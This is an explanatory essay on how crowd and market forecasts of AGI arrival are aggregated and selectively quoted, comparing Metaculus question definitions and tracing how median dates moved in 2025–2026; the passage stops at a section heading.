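# Selective citation of crowd forecasts in debates about AI

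## What a crowd forecast of AI says and how it can be quoted selectively

A crowd forecast combines many people's predictions into a single number or a range of outcomes with probabilities. Such forecasts cover elections, epidemics and wars, and in recent years they have also covered when artificial intelligence will match people across most intellectual work, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how likely AI is to do great harm. They come from websites that collect predictions, markets where traders bet on events, and panels of experts. The results differ, partly because the questions, the people answering them and the dates vary, so anyone arguing about AI in public can choose among several forecasts. Selective citation means quoting the forecast that supports one's view and omitting comparable ones that do not.

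### How a platform makes one number out of many

Metaculus is probably the forecasting platform that people quote most in these debates. It collects predictions on set questions and scores them once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the question of when AGI will arrive as one of the site's most cited. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability. Forecasters stake no money but compete for leaderboard places and, in some contests, prizes.

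The site's headline figure is a community median, which gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. A median is the middle value, with half of the forecasts on each side. Metaculus shows how it can move using three imaginary forecasters. On the first day Alex says 80 per cent and Bailey 60, and the site shows 70, halfway between them. On the second day Cedar joins at 20 per cent, and the figure falls to 60. If Cedar had said 1 per cent, the median would still be 60, but the plain average would have been 47 instead of 53. Platforms favour medians because a few extreme answers barely move them. After the third day Bailey withdraws, and the figure falls to 50. The median has now fallen by twenty points, although no forecaster changed their mind. Someone who saw only the first and last values would probably report that opinion had shifted.

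For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts into one distribution. It publishes the median and the two quartiles, which are the dates by which the crowd gives the event a 25% and a 75% chance of having happened. The distance between the quartiles is the usual measure of spread. In 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. For the "first general AI system", which has to meet harder conditions, the median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The exact days come from the calculation, and forecasters need not have had them in mind. About 1,800 people had answered the weak AGI question and 1,900 the general AI question, but a crowd can be much smaller. A question on the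 same list about world income per head five years after AGI had 17 forecasters.

What the forecasters predict is fixed by the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer to a question. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and its administrators go by them even where the background text suggests something else. An early version of the weak AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, asked for one unified system that could do four things:

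- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level of a prize called the Loebner Silver;
- score 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

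The general AI question also requires robotic skill. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives the example of assembling a scale model of a Ferrari. A writer who reports either date as the year when "forecasters expect AGI" leaves out these conditions, and readers will assume their own definition of AGI.

### Market prices and expert panels

In a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. People commonly read a price of 30 cents as a 30 per cent chance, because the price settles where buying and selling balance. At that price, a trader who thinks the chance is 40 per cent buys, expecting to gain ten cents on each contract, and a trader who thinks it is 20 per cent sells.

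Economists dispute whether that balance point is the traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) considered traders who care only about expected gain and therefore stake their whole budget on one side. A "yes" contract and a "no" contract together cost a dollar, so at a price of 75 cents three quarters of the money is on "yes". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders have also bet on "yes". The price *p* is then the share of traders who think the chance is higher than *p*, and the average belief of all traders can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². Manski's example is a 2002 contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents. On his assumptions, the traders' average belief was somewhere between 56 and 94 per cent. The price also does not show how widely beliefs vary, since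 it can be the same whether the traders nearly agree or divide into two certain and opposite camps.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything they have. They assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, a standard form of caution about risk, and so buy in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. Purchases and sales then balance only when the price equals the average belief. Under other assumptions about risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the average belief. If rich and poor traders hold different beliefs, the price shifts towards those of the rich.

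This reply seems the better guide to ordinary markets, because Manski's all-or-nothing bettor is an extreme case. He more or less concedes this when he warns that his equations may not hold under different assumptions. The reply is weakest for very likely and very unlikely events, where Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the largest gaps between price and average belief. That matters for AI catastrophe, since at a price of 5 cents, Manski's formula allows an average belief anywhere from 0.25% to almost 10%.

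A forecasting tournament groups questions around a theme and rewards the most accurate entrants. The organiser of an expert panel chooses who answers, whereas a platform takes forecasts from whoever turns up and a market from whoever is willing to bet. The best-known panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI's own description, the panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, plus 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic events. A panel's advantage is that it reports these groups separately. On average, the experts gave a 63 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at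 least as much as electricity or the car, while the public gave 43 per cent.

A panel's percentages can be shares of people, which are easily mistaken for probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that before the American presidential election of 2004, about 62 per cent of people in the polls thought George W. Bush was more likely to win, while a contract on his re-election cost 55 cents. The poll figure measured how many people held that view, but not how sure they were. FRI confused the two when it first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. After readers pointed this out in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI reworded the claim in both the post and the full report.

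### Who quotes the forecasts

Four groups do most of the quoting. Risk advocates argue that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that governments and companies should slow or control its development. Accelerationists want faster development and little regulation because delay also harms people, such as patients for whom a cure comes too late. AI company spokespeople represent the firms that build the leading systems, and generally hold that these systems will soon be very capable and that their own firm can build them responsibly. Critics doubt that AGI is near, that AI could wipe out humanity, or that forecasts can settle either question.

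An early date for AGI helps the first of these groups argue that the danger is urgent, the second that the benefits are close, and the third that the company is worth investing in. A late date is more useful to critics, although those who reject such forecasts altogether are in an awkward position when they quote one. Accelerationists and critics favor different dates, but both have reason to prefer a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

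Some people belong to more than one party. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027, and warned that May that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. Parties also overlap with the crowds they quote. Twenty of the 76 industry members of LEAP worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. These overlaps bear on whether a forecast counts as independent support for what such people already say, though they don't make the forecast wrong.

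### Six choices open to a speaker

Anyone who quotes a crowd forecast has to choose which question's forecast to use. A hypothetical speaker who says "Forecasters expect AGI in 2027" is using the forecast for the weak AGI question. The forecast for the harder question, on the same page, was 2030.

The speaker also chooses which date or dates to cite. A speaker could accurately say "Within a year, forecasters have brought AGI forward by more than two years" about the general AI question, whose median was June 2033 at the end of October 2025. Over the same period, the median for the weak AGI question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), moved about six weeks earlier, from 17 October 2027 to 3 September 2027.

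A speaker can also choose which platform to cite. "People with their own money at stake give AGI by 2030 only a 30 per cent chance" (an invented speaker and figure) leaves out Metaculus. It also leaves out LEAP, whose members answered a question about AGI timelines in 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. Even within one source, a speaker may be able to choose between crowds. "Americans doubt that AI will matter as much as electricity" fits the public's 43 per cent, but a speaker who wanted to claim the opposite could cite the experts' 63 per cent from the same survey.

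The choice of statistic is harder to notice, because the speaker can quote the same question on the same day. "There is a one-in-four chance of general AI by March 2028" and "There is a one-in-four chance that we will still be waiting in October 2036" describe the same Metaculus distribution. A listener who hears only the first will think the crowd expects general AI much sooner than a listener who hears only the second.

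Speakers often cite the forecasters' past success alongside the forecast, as in "The forecasters who beat the betting markets at the 2022 midterms now expect general AI in 2030." The claim about the midterms rests on Metaculus's own comparison of itself with the markets. There are many election questions, and they resolve within months, whereas the general AI question has never resolved. The people who answered it also may not be the ones who did well on the elections.

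### Telling selection from preference

Speakers can't cite every forecast, and there are good reasons to prefer one source. A speaker may trust markets because bad guesses cost money there, a panel because its members are known, or the general AI question because its conditions are closer to what they mean by AGI. It is also fair to leave out a forecast of a different event. A complaint of selective citation is reasonable when the omitted forecast concerns much the same event at much the same time and would have changed the audience's impression.

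One of two tests that help to separate the cases is to ask whether the speaker would still cite this source if its number were reversed. Nobody can observe the answer, but the speaker's stated reason is some evidence. "I use markets because traders lose money when they are wrong" would apply just as well to an unwelcome price. "This forecast finally takes the danger seriously" is a reason to cite the forecast only when its number is high.

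The other test is whether the speaker also cited the source when its forecast conflicted with their view. Old articles, testimony and posts may show this. For example, they may show that a risk advocate quoted a platform's median date while it was moving closer and stopped when it moved away, or that a critic did the reverse. The test can mislead when speakers take their opinion from the source, because the forecast then never conflicts with their view. A better test for these speakers is whether their opinion moved when the forecast did. Many speakers have also quoted a forecast only once, which is too little to show a habit.

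Readers can use published text to establish what a speaker quoted, whether the wording matched the question, and which comparable forecasts were public that day. Sometimes they can also establish that the missing figure was on the same page the speaker used. They cannot establish motive this way, because the speaker may have copied the number from someone else, or an editor may have cut the second half of the sentence.

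A dispute from 2026 illustrates the difference. FRI had asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark, and published both a blog post and a full report. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the post lacked nuance present in the report. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Readers can compare the two documents to judge whether the post lacks nuance, but the comparison can't show why any nuance was left out, since people shorten reports for many reasons.

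## Choosing the question: a 96 per cent forecast of human-machine parity and two definitions of AGI

The crowd forecast on Metaculus that machines will match human intelligence before 2040 has been near 100 per cent since at least 2024. Anthony (2016) opened the question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, in December 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reported 96 per cent from over 1,300 forecasters. In November 2025 the question was still open and the forecast was again 96 per cent, from about 2,800 forecasters. A minority of forecasters gave much lower numbers, so in October 2024 the median was 97.5 per cent (a one in forty chance that parity will not come in time) but the average was 83.2 per cent (a one in six chance).

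Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such forecasts should guide policy on AI catastrophe. They agreed with the 96 per cent forecast, but only as an answer to the question as written. They wrote that if the forecast meant what it seems to mean, they would favour making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. But they called the question's definition "so watered down" that the forecast meant little for policy.

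The definition of parity describes a test that does not have to take place. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a play-money market, reproduces its terms. Three expert interviewers give the same two-hour exam to a machine and three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Everyone may use the internet but not consult another person, and a neutral marker scores the answers without knowing whose they are. On Metaculus, the machine reaches parity if it outscores at least two of the three students.

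Narayanan and Kapoor describe the parity test as performance on graduate exams in the three subjects. The wording is broader, since the interviewers may choose any exam questions and have instructions to favour the humans. The test is hard as an exam. One physics graduate from a top university wrote on a forum that he was not at all confident of passing, and the conditions in the early version of the weak AGI question were described as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the parity test.

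The stronger part of their objection is that a hard exam can still be the wrong measure. They argue that exam results have so little construct validity (they measure so little of what people take them to measure) that we cannot even use them to predict whether AI will replace workers. Events in 2026 fit this. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though none of them had solved the hardest problem the year before. The same essay had also set a more open-ended target, which was to make an original text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play from a one-paragraph request. Two current AI models judged that no system had clearly met it. A game is only one example and the models are odd judges, but the contrast matters for the parity question because a student who could win at the olympiad could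 probably do many other things, and it is much less safe to infer this about a machine.

A speaker who says "Forecasters are 96 per cent sure that machines will match humans by 2040" therefore misleads, although every figure is correct. In 2025 the crowd on the same website's general AI question gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would come after June 2045. The two forecasts are compatible because they concern different achievements. The critics Narayanan and Kapoor also chose the parity question as their main example of an AI milestone, which made the platform's definitions look more like school exams than they are. The general AI question also requires a long conversation under hostile questioning and some work with physical parts, though neither question requires a machine to hold a job.

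### What a system would have to do

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a play-money copy of the general AI question, gives its conditions in full. The table compares them with those of the early weak AGI question.

| | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
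| Knowledge and language | 90 per cent on the ambiguous sentences of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90 per cent on average, and at least 75 per cent in every subject, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90 per cent at the first attempt on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test |
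| Action | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that people can read |

Both lists require a single "unified" system, so a developer cannot combine four specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example. A typical college graduate should find everything on the weak AGI list easy, whereas only some humans need to be able to do the tasks on the general AI list.

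By 2026 the mathematics condition for weak AGI no longer looks like an obstacle, given the olympiad scores, though the early version also said the training data should contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders would struggle to check that for a model trained on much of the web. People disagree about the other obstacles. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the conversation test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with opponents. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system.

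Another problem with the conversation test is that nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more. The last contest took place in 2019, in a very different format from earlier ones. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted five forecasters and was over in about a month. The weak AGI question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone will have to decide which tests qualify.

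Among the general AI conditions, the knowledge test is the closest to being met. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduces a harder exam, states that language models now exceed 90 per cent on MMLU. But an average above 90 can still include a subject below 75. A separate Metaculus question on this condition, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025, with a median date of 5 January 2026 and a lower quartile of 31 December 2024. The forecasters therefore saw a one-in-four chance that the condition had already been met by the end of 2024.

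The programming condition is hard to judge because few people seem to run the test, APPS. In his February 2025 survey of AGI questions, Ånestrand found a score of 22 per cent for GPT-4, a model from 2023, but none for most of the best newer models. He guessed from another programming test that OpenAI's o3 would get more than half of APPS right, but acknowledged that errors in APPS might make 90 per cent hard to reach. If they didn't, he thought the robotics condition would probably take longest.

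Other forecasts support this. In October 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for an AI passing a long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, about four years before its date for general AI. Robotics probably explains most of that difference, because AI systems were quickly mastering tests of knowledge and programming. The comparison is rough, because only 175 people had answered the question about the Turing test and its terms were not identical.

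Anyone who thinks AGI doesn't require the ability to handle physical objects should therefore expect it earlier than the general AI date. But neither definition requires months of work on one project or a new scientific idea. Anyone who defines AGI as a machine that can take over an office worker's or a researcher's job may have to wait until after both dates.

The wording has also changed. The weak AGI question once had "the first Artificial General Intelligence system" in its title, and "weakly general" was added later. Writers who called it the AGI question before then were using the platform's own wording. When a forum post quoted an old definition by one question writer, he replied that it was out of date and that he had since published a clearer one.

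How the questions resolve is also open to dispute. Under the early weak AGI rules, either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers settles the question. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. For general AI, such a committee can also declare the conditions met without waiting for a developer. A company that wants to announce AGI could therefore help settle the forecast that journalists use to check its claim, although Metaculus has some room to reject a statement as not credible.

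### When writers shorten the question to "AGI"

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* takes its headline from the weak AGI question. The article distinguishes weaker from stronger general AI but introduces both as human-like AI that can flexibly solve challenging tasks. A reader who saw only the headline would not know that the 2026 date was for a program that does school mathematics and plays a video game from 1984.

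In one forum discussion, a risk advocate used the Metaculus conditions in an argument about human extinction. Another user objected that nothing in them implied danger. The advocate conceded that a step was missing and added that such a system could automate AI research, improve itself rapidly and become lethally intelligent. He also argued that one system able to do four such different things without special training for them would be able to do much else. That is a reasonable argument about a person who passes all four tests, but applying it to a machine requires assuming that success on tests carries over to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this, and the forecasters had not been asked about that step.

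Platforms shorten their questions too. A large clock on Manifold's AI page takes its date from the market *AGI When?*, where traders bet on the year in which a system can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The market's full title includes that criterion in brackets, but people can easily leave it out when they repeat the date elsewhere.

Ånestrand's survey is a better example, and it also shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. He introduced the general AI question as Metaculus's question about the arrival of AGI, then listed its conditions and called it only a "rough proxy". The question's median forecast was then mid-2030, with quartiles of 28 December 2026 and 27 March 2039. Manifold traders put the chance of AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can at 47 per cent before 2028 and 57 per cent before 2029. Ånestrand considered Manifold's definition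 more subjective but closer to what AGI means.

Ånestrand found a third kind of question on the betting markets, about whether OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025. Polymarket put the chance at 27 per cent and Kalshi at 24, while Manifold put the chance of AGI itself that year at only 14. On those figures, traders thought an announcement was more likely than AGI itself. Ånestrand suspected that OpenAI might make one as marketing. He also mentioned a definition agreed between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI is a system that can generate at least 100 billion dollars in profit. Meeting that definition would be a different event from the other two.

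In February 2025, a speaker could say that forecasters gave AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2028 or by the middle of 2030, or that there was a one-in-four chance of it arriving within the year. The last claim would have mistaken a forecast about AGI being announced for one about it arriving. The first two dates may differ partly because Manifold and Metaculus have different users, and not only because the definitions of AGI differ.

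Asking about transformative AI instead of AGI gives an even later date. In *When will we have transformative AI?*, will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about AI that transforms the world, which usually means a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In February 2026, the estimate from 169 forecasters was May 2040. A critic who wanted a distant date could cite this estimate, but questions about the definition or the number of forecasters would weaken the case.

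Some writers do keep the terms apart. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament with other estimates and marks which of those estimates concern "human-level machine intelligence". It explains that this means outperforming people at all tasks, whereas transformative AI might only complement them at some. The notes make the comparison slower to read, but without them a reader would think the dates were conflicting forecasts of the same event.

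### Superintelligence before general AI

Metaculus also asks how many months will separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people. Forum users noticed that the crowd's answer did not fit its dates for the two kinds of AGI. The crowd then expected general AI in 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first weak AGI. That would put superintelligence in about 2028, a decade before the crowd expected a system that could hold its own in a two-hour conversation and build a model car. One user said that people had pointed this out at least twice before and that forecasters still had not corrected it.

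The mismatch has since shrunk. In a 2025 reading, the forecast on Anthony's weak AGI question was November 2027, and the expected delay from weak AGI to superintelligence was 36.4 months. Superintelligence would then arrive in November 2030, about two and a half years before general AI. In 2026, Metaculus showed a delay of 28.1 months. Counting from the weak AGI date of September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before general AI.

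However, adding medians in this way can mislead. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to be one, two or nine years away, and the further delay is equally likely to be one, two or nine years, however long the first wait was. Each median is two years, so their sum is four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, with a median of ten. The real forecast for the delay is also lopsided, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months, so a proper calculation might well put superintelligence after general AI. The effect is weaker if a later weak AGI tends to mean a longer delay, and it disappears if it always does.

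This could account for the ten months in 2026. It is a much less plausible explanation for the ten years that the forum users found, when the expected delay was only ten months. The crowds also differ, since only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question in 2026, far fewer than had answered the one on general AI. But some forecasters probably answered the superintelligence question with an ordinary idea of AGI in mind. Superintelligence might come only months after a machine that can do any intellectual work, including AI research, but it would take longer to follow a program that has explored 24 rooms of an Atari game.

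That suspicion applies to the AGI questions too. One forum user thought it unclear how many forecasters had read the detailed conditions. Another expected forecasters to give quite a lot of weight to the exact conditions rather than the general feel of the question, and complained that people who quoted the forecast did not.

We can't tell from the published numbers whether forecasters are going by a question's title or its written conditions. The dates for weak and general AI are years apart, so forecasters do treat the two questions differently, but the word "weakly" in the title would be enough to explain that. Careful reading earns points on Metaculus only once a question resolves, which may be years away for these questions. Regular forecasters presumably know that administrators go by the written conditions, and some have argued about them at length in the comments. It seems safest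 to assume that some forecasters use the title and others the conditions, in which case the median does not entirely reflect either definition.

### How far the defence of narrow conditions goes

Platforms have good reason to write conditions like these. If a question has no clear answer, nobody can score the forecasts, and forecasters have to guess what the judge will think as well as what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that avoiding ambiguous outcomes is extremely important, and explain that forecasters therefore define AGI through fairly narrow skills.

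Questions with looser resolution criteria depend on the judgement of whoever resolves them. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was to resolve by the agreement of "industry experts". One user wanted to bet but refused those terms, saying that such experts are biased. In the play-money market on parity before 2030, if nobody holds the exam, the market's creator will settle the question at his own estimate of the chance that an existing system could pass. He has promised not to trade, but the 74 per cent price is still partly a forecast of his opinion. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a council to answer broader questions, such as how long it will take for a free model to match the first AI that could automate 65 per cent of current labour. Unlike a multiple-choice test, a council can consider real work, but forecasters would first have to trust its members.

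A question's conditions can also be too strict for one purpose and too loose for another. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the system which settles the general AI question would not deserve to be called AGI. That figure is weak evidence, because only seven people had traded and the market's creator will decide the outcome by his own sense of the term. But the worry that the conditions are too loose is sound, and it is the opposite of Ånestrand's complaint that the robotics condition is too strict.

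This defence covers the people who write the questions, but not a speaker who replaces the conditions with "AGI" or "human-level AI", because the speaker could usually fit a short description in the same sentence, such as "a system that can pass a long Turing test, score well on academic and programming tests, and assemble a model car". The defence also weakens as a question gets older. When a prize closes or developers stop reporting a test, the condition stays in the question even though it has become much less useful as a sign of progress.

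Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of consequences, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, and studies of how people do their jobs with AI assistance. They admit that these are harder to define and measure. But a question about employment in a specific occupation, resolved using a specific set of official statistics, could be as exact as one about a programming test. Speakers on every side would probably quote it less because it would not give a date for AGI.

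## Choosing the date: one AGI forecast quoted as acceleration and as delay

Even for a single question, the crowd's forecast changes from week to week. Anyone who says that AGI is getting closer or further away has picked two of these forecasts to compare, and listeners rarely know how the speaker chose the earlier one.

Metaculus opened the weak AGI question in January 2020 and the general AI question in August 2020. The Decoder gives the weak AGI question's median as 2050 in early 2020, later as October 2042, and about a year after that as January 2026. That month has now passed and the question is still open. The table below gives readings from the end of 2024 onwards, mostly from copies of the two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Two readings from early 2026 come from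 copies on another site, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Wait for weak AGI | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | – | – | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
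| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

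The first two dates are when someone saved the page, and the forecasts on it may be a little older. The forecast date for general AI came almost two years closer over that winter, moved more than three years further away by the end of October 2025, and a year later was nearly back to its February 2025 value.

### Later and sooner at the same time

Between 30 October and 20 June 2026, the weak AGI date on the page moved eight months later and the general AI date moved four months earlier. A speaker could therefore have truthfully said either "Forecasters are pushing AGI back" or "Forecasters are bringing AGI forward", depending on which date they cited. By late July, the weak AGI date was about nine months later than it had been in November 2025, and the general AI date was about eight months earlier.

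A listener would have learned little about AI from either statement. At every reading from July 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for weak AGI was 20 to 25 months away, so it moved later by roughly a month each month. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks that weak AGI, whenever it has not yet arrived, has a 29 per cent chance of arriving in the next year. The chance that it does not arrive within two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about half, so her median is two years away. If a year passes without it, her median is still two years away, but the date is a year later.

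On 18 July 2025 the forecasters gave weak AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50 per cent by May 2027 and 75 per cent by May 2030. It did not arrive by the end of December. Someone who held those beliefs and learned nothing else would remove the first 25 per cent and find the median of the remaining 75. That new median is the old 62.5 per cent point (25 plus half of 75), which lies between May 2027 and May 2030, probably in 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, so the passage of time without weak AGI could account for the entire delay.

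The apparent acceleration of general AI was too small to mean much. Between 26 February and 15 March 2026 the median date moved earlier by seven months, and by 20 June it had moved later by five. When a forecast swings that much within weeks, a four-month difference between two chosen days is weak evidence of acceleration or delay.

The quartiles changed more than the median. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the lower quartile for general AI moved five months later, from October 2028 to March 2029, while the upper quartile moved four years earlier, from June 2045 to June 2041. The crowd now thought both very early and very late dates were less likely, and neither speaker's sentence would have conveyed this.

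### Why the dates moved in 2025

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) traced the year's larger swings to reasons people gave at the time. He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on the risks of AI. People expected AGI sooner after OpenAI released o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The heads of several AI companies began to speak of AGI within two to five years. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, also drew a large audience.

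Timelines lengthened again in the second half of the year. Developers had trained the new models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight, but it mostly did not. More than two thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving the models longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Wiblin argued that the world did not have enough chips to lengthen the thinking time by the same proportion again. He gave the Metaculus date for general AI as July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later, a delay of two years and four months.

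Some of the evidence could be read as making automation by an early date less likely and automation by a later date more likely, and a median date cannot show both changes. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. It also presented a reasonable case that 2025 had made automation by 2033 more likely, since a fairly fast trend had held up, but did not treat this as outweighing the disappointments.

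The mood then reversed so quickly that Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, called his January episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing" he had ever published. In December 2025, thousands of programmers had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish sizeable projects without supervision. By July 2026, his new evidence included a finding that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which undercut one of his own explanations for the delay. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charted individual forecasters and found that most who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

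The Metaculus forecast was slower to change. In June 2026 its date for general AI was only nine months earlier than the one Wiblin had quoted in January, and most of the shift to earlier dates came after July. A speaker who reported "the mood among forecasters" that spring would have given a different answer from one who reported the Metaculus median.

### The year 2033 as collapse and as delay

Around the turn of 2026, two writers drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same Metaculus figure for general AI. TechBullion, a technology site, compared it with the crowd's median in 2020, which it said was about 50 years away. It wrote that the date had "collapsed" from 2070 to 2033 and that the compression was accelerating. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critic's late 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Metaculus had put AGI at 2030 "early in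 the year" and had since moved to 2033, and compared this to kicking a can down the road.

The starting value for 2020 is hard to confirm. The Decoder's figures put weak AGI 30 years away early that year, when the general AI question did not yet exist. One forum user recalled that the forecast on one of the AGI questions was 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 by October 2021. If that was the general AI question, a speaker who started in August 2020 could have said in early 2026 that the date had hardly moved in over five years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also gives the figure of 50 years, and a graph caption there calls it a mean. A few forecasts of the distant future can pull a mean far beyond the median, which might explain part of the gap. The weak AGI forecast did move much earlier, from 2050 to 2027, but the size of the change for general AI depends heavily on the starting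 month in 2020 and on whether the average is a mean or a median.

TechBullion's claim that the forecast wait for AGI was shrinking at an accelerating rate was wrong for the most recent year. 80,000 Hours gave the same figures as of February 2026, a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033, and also started from the 2020 forecast of 50 years. But it then said that both dates had moved two years later in the last year, which is enough to stop a reader from concluding that they were still getting earlier. Including this is to the organisation's credit, since a later date makes its case for working on AI risk less urgent.

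The critic's starting value is accurate. The copy from February 2025 shows April 2030, and Ånestrand's survey that month also put the median in mid-2030. Wiblin's figure of July 2031 is from the first days of January, when the date was still falling, and a copy from December 2024 shows January 2032. The delay to June 2033 is three years and two months from the February reading, just under two years from Wiblin's, and 17 months from the December one. The critic started from the reading that gives the longest delay, but this may not have been deliberate, since "early in the year" is a reasonable description of February.

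The passage of time explains much less of this delay than of the one for weak AGI. Between 9 August and 30 October 2025, the median for general AI moved eleven months later. On 9 August the crowd gave only a one-in-four chance of general AI before the end of November 2027, so it had put very little probability on arrival by 30 October. Either forecasters had changed their minds or different forecasters had come to dominate the figure, so the critic was right to treat the delay as more than the passage of time.

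The critic is less sure what should follow. He or she accepts that postponing a forecast is not wrong in itself, and asks when a reasonable adjustment becomes the same mistake made repeatedly. A footnote to the post extends the trend of three years of delay per year, which would put the median at 2057 by 2033, but the critic calls this kind of extrapolation ridiculous. Later readings support that judgment, because the date was back in 2030 by October 2026.

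### Sacks's post on "Doomer narratives"

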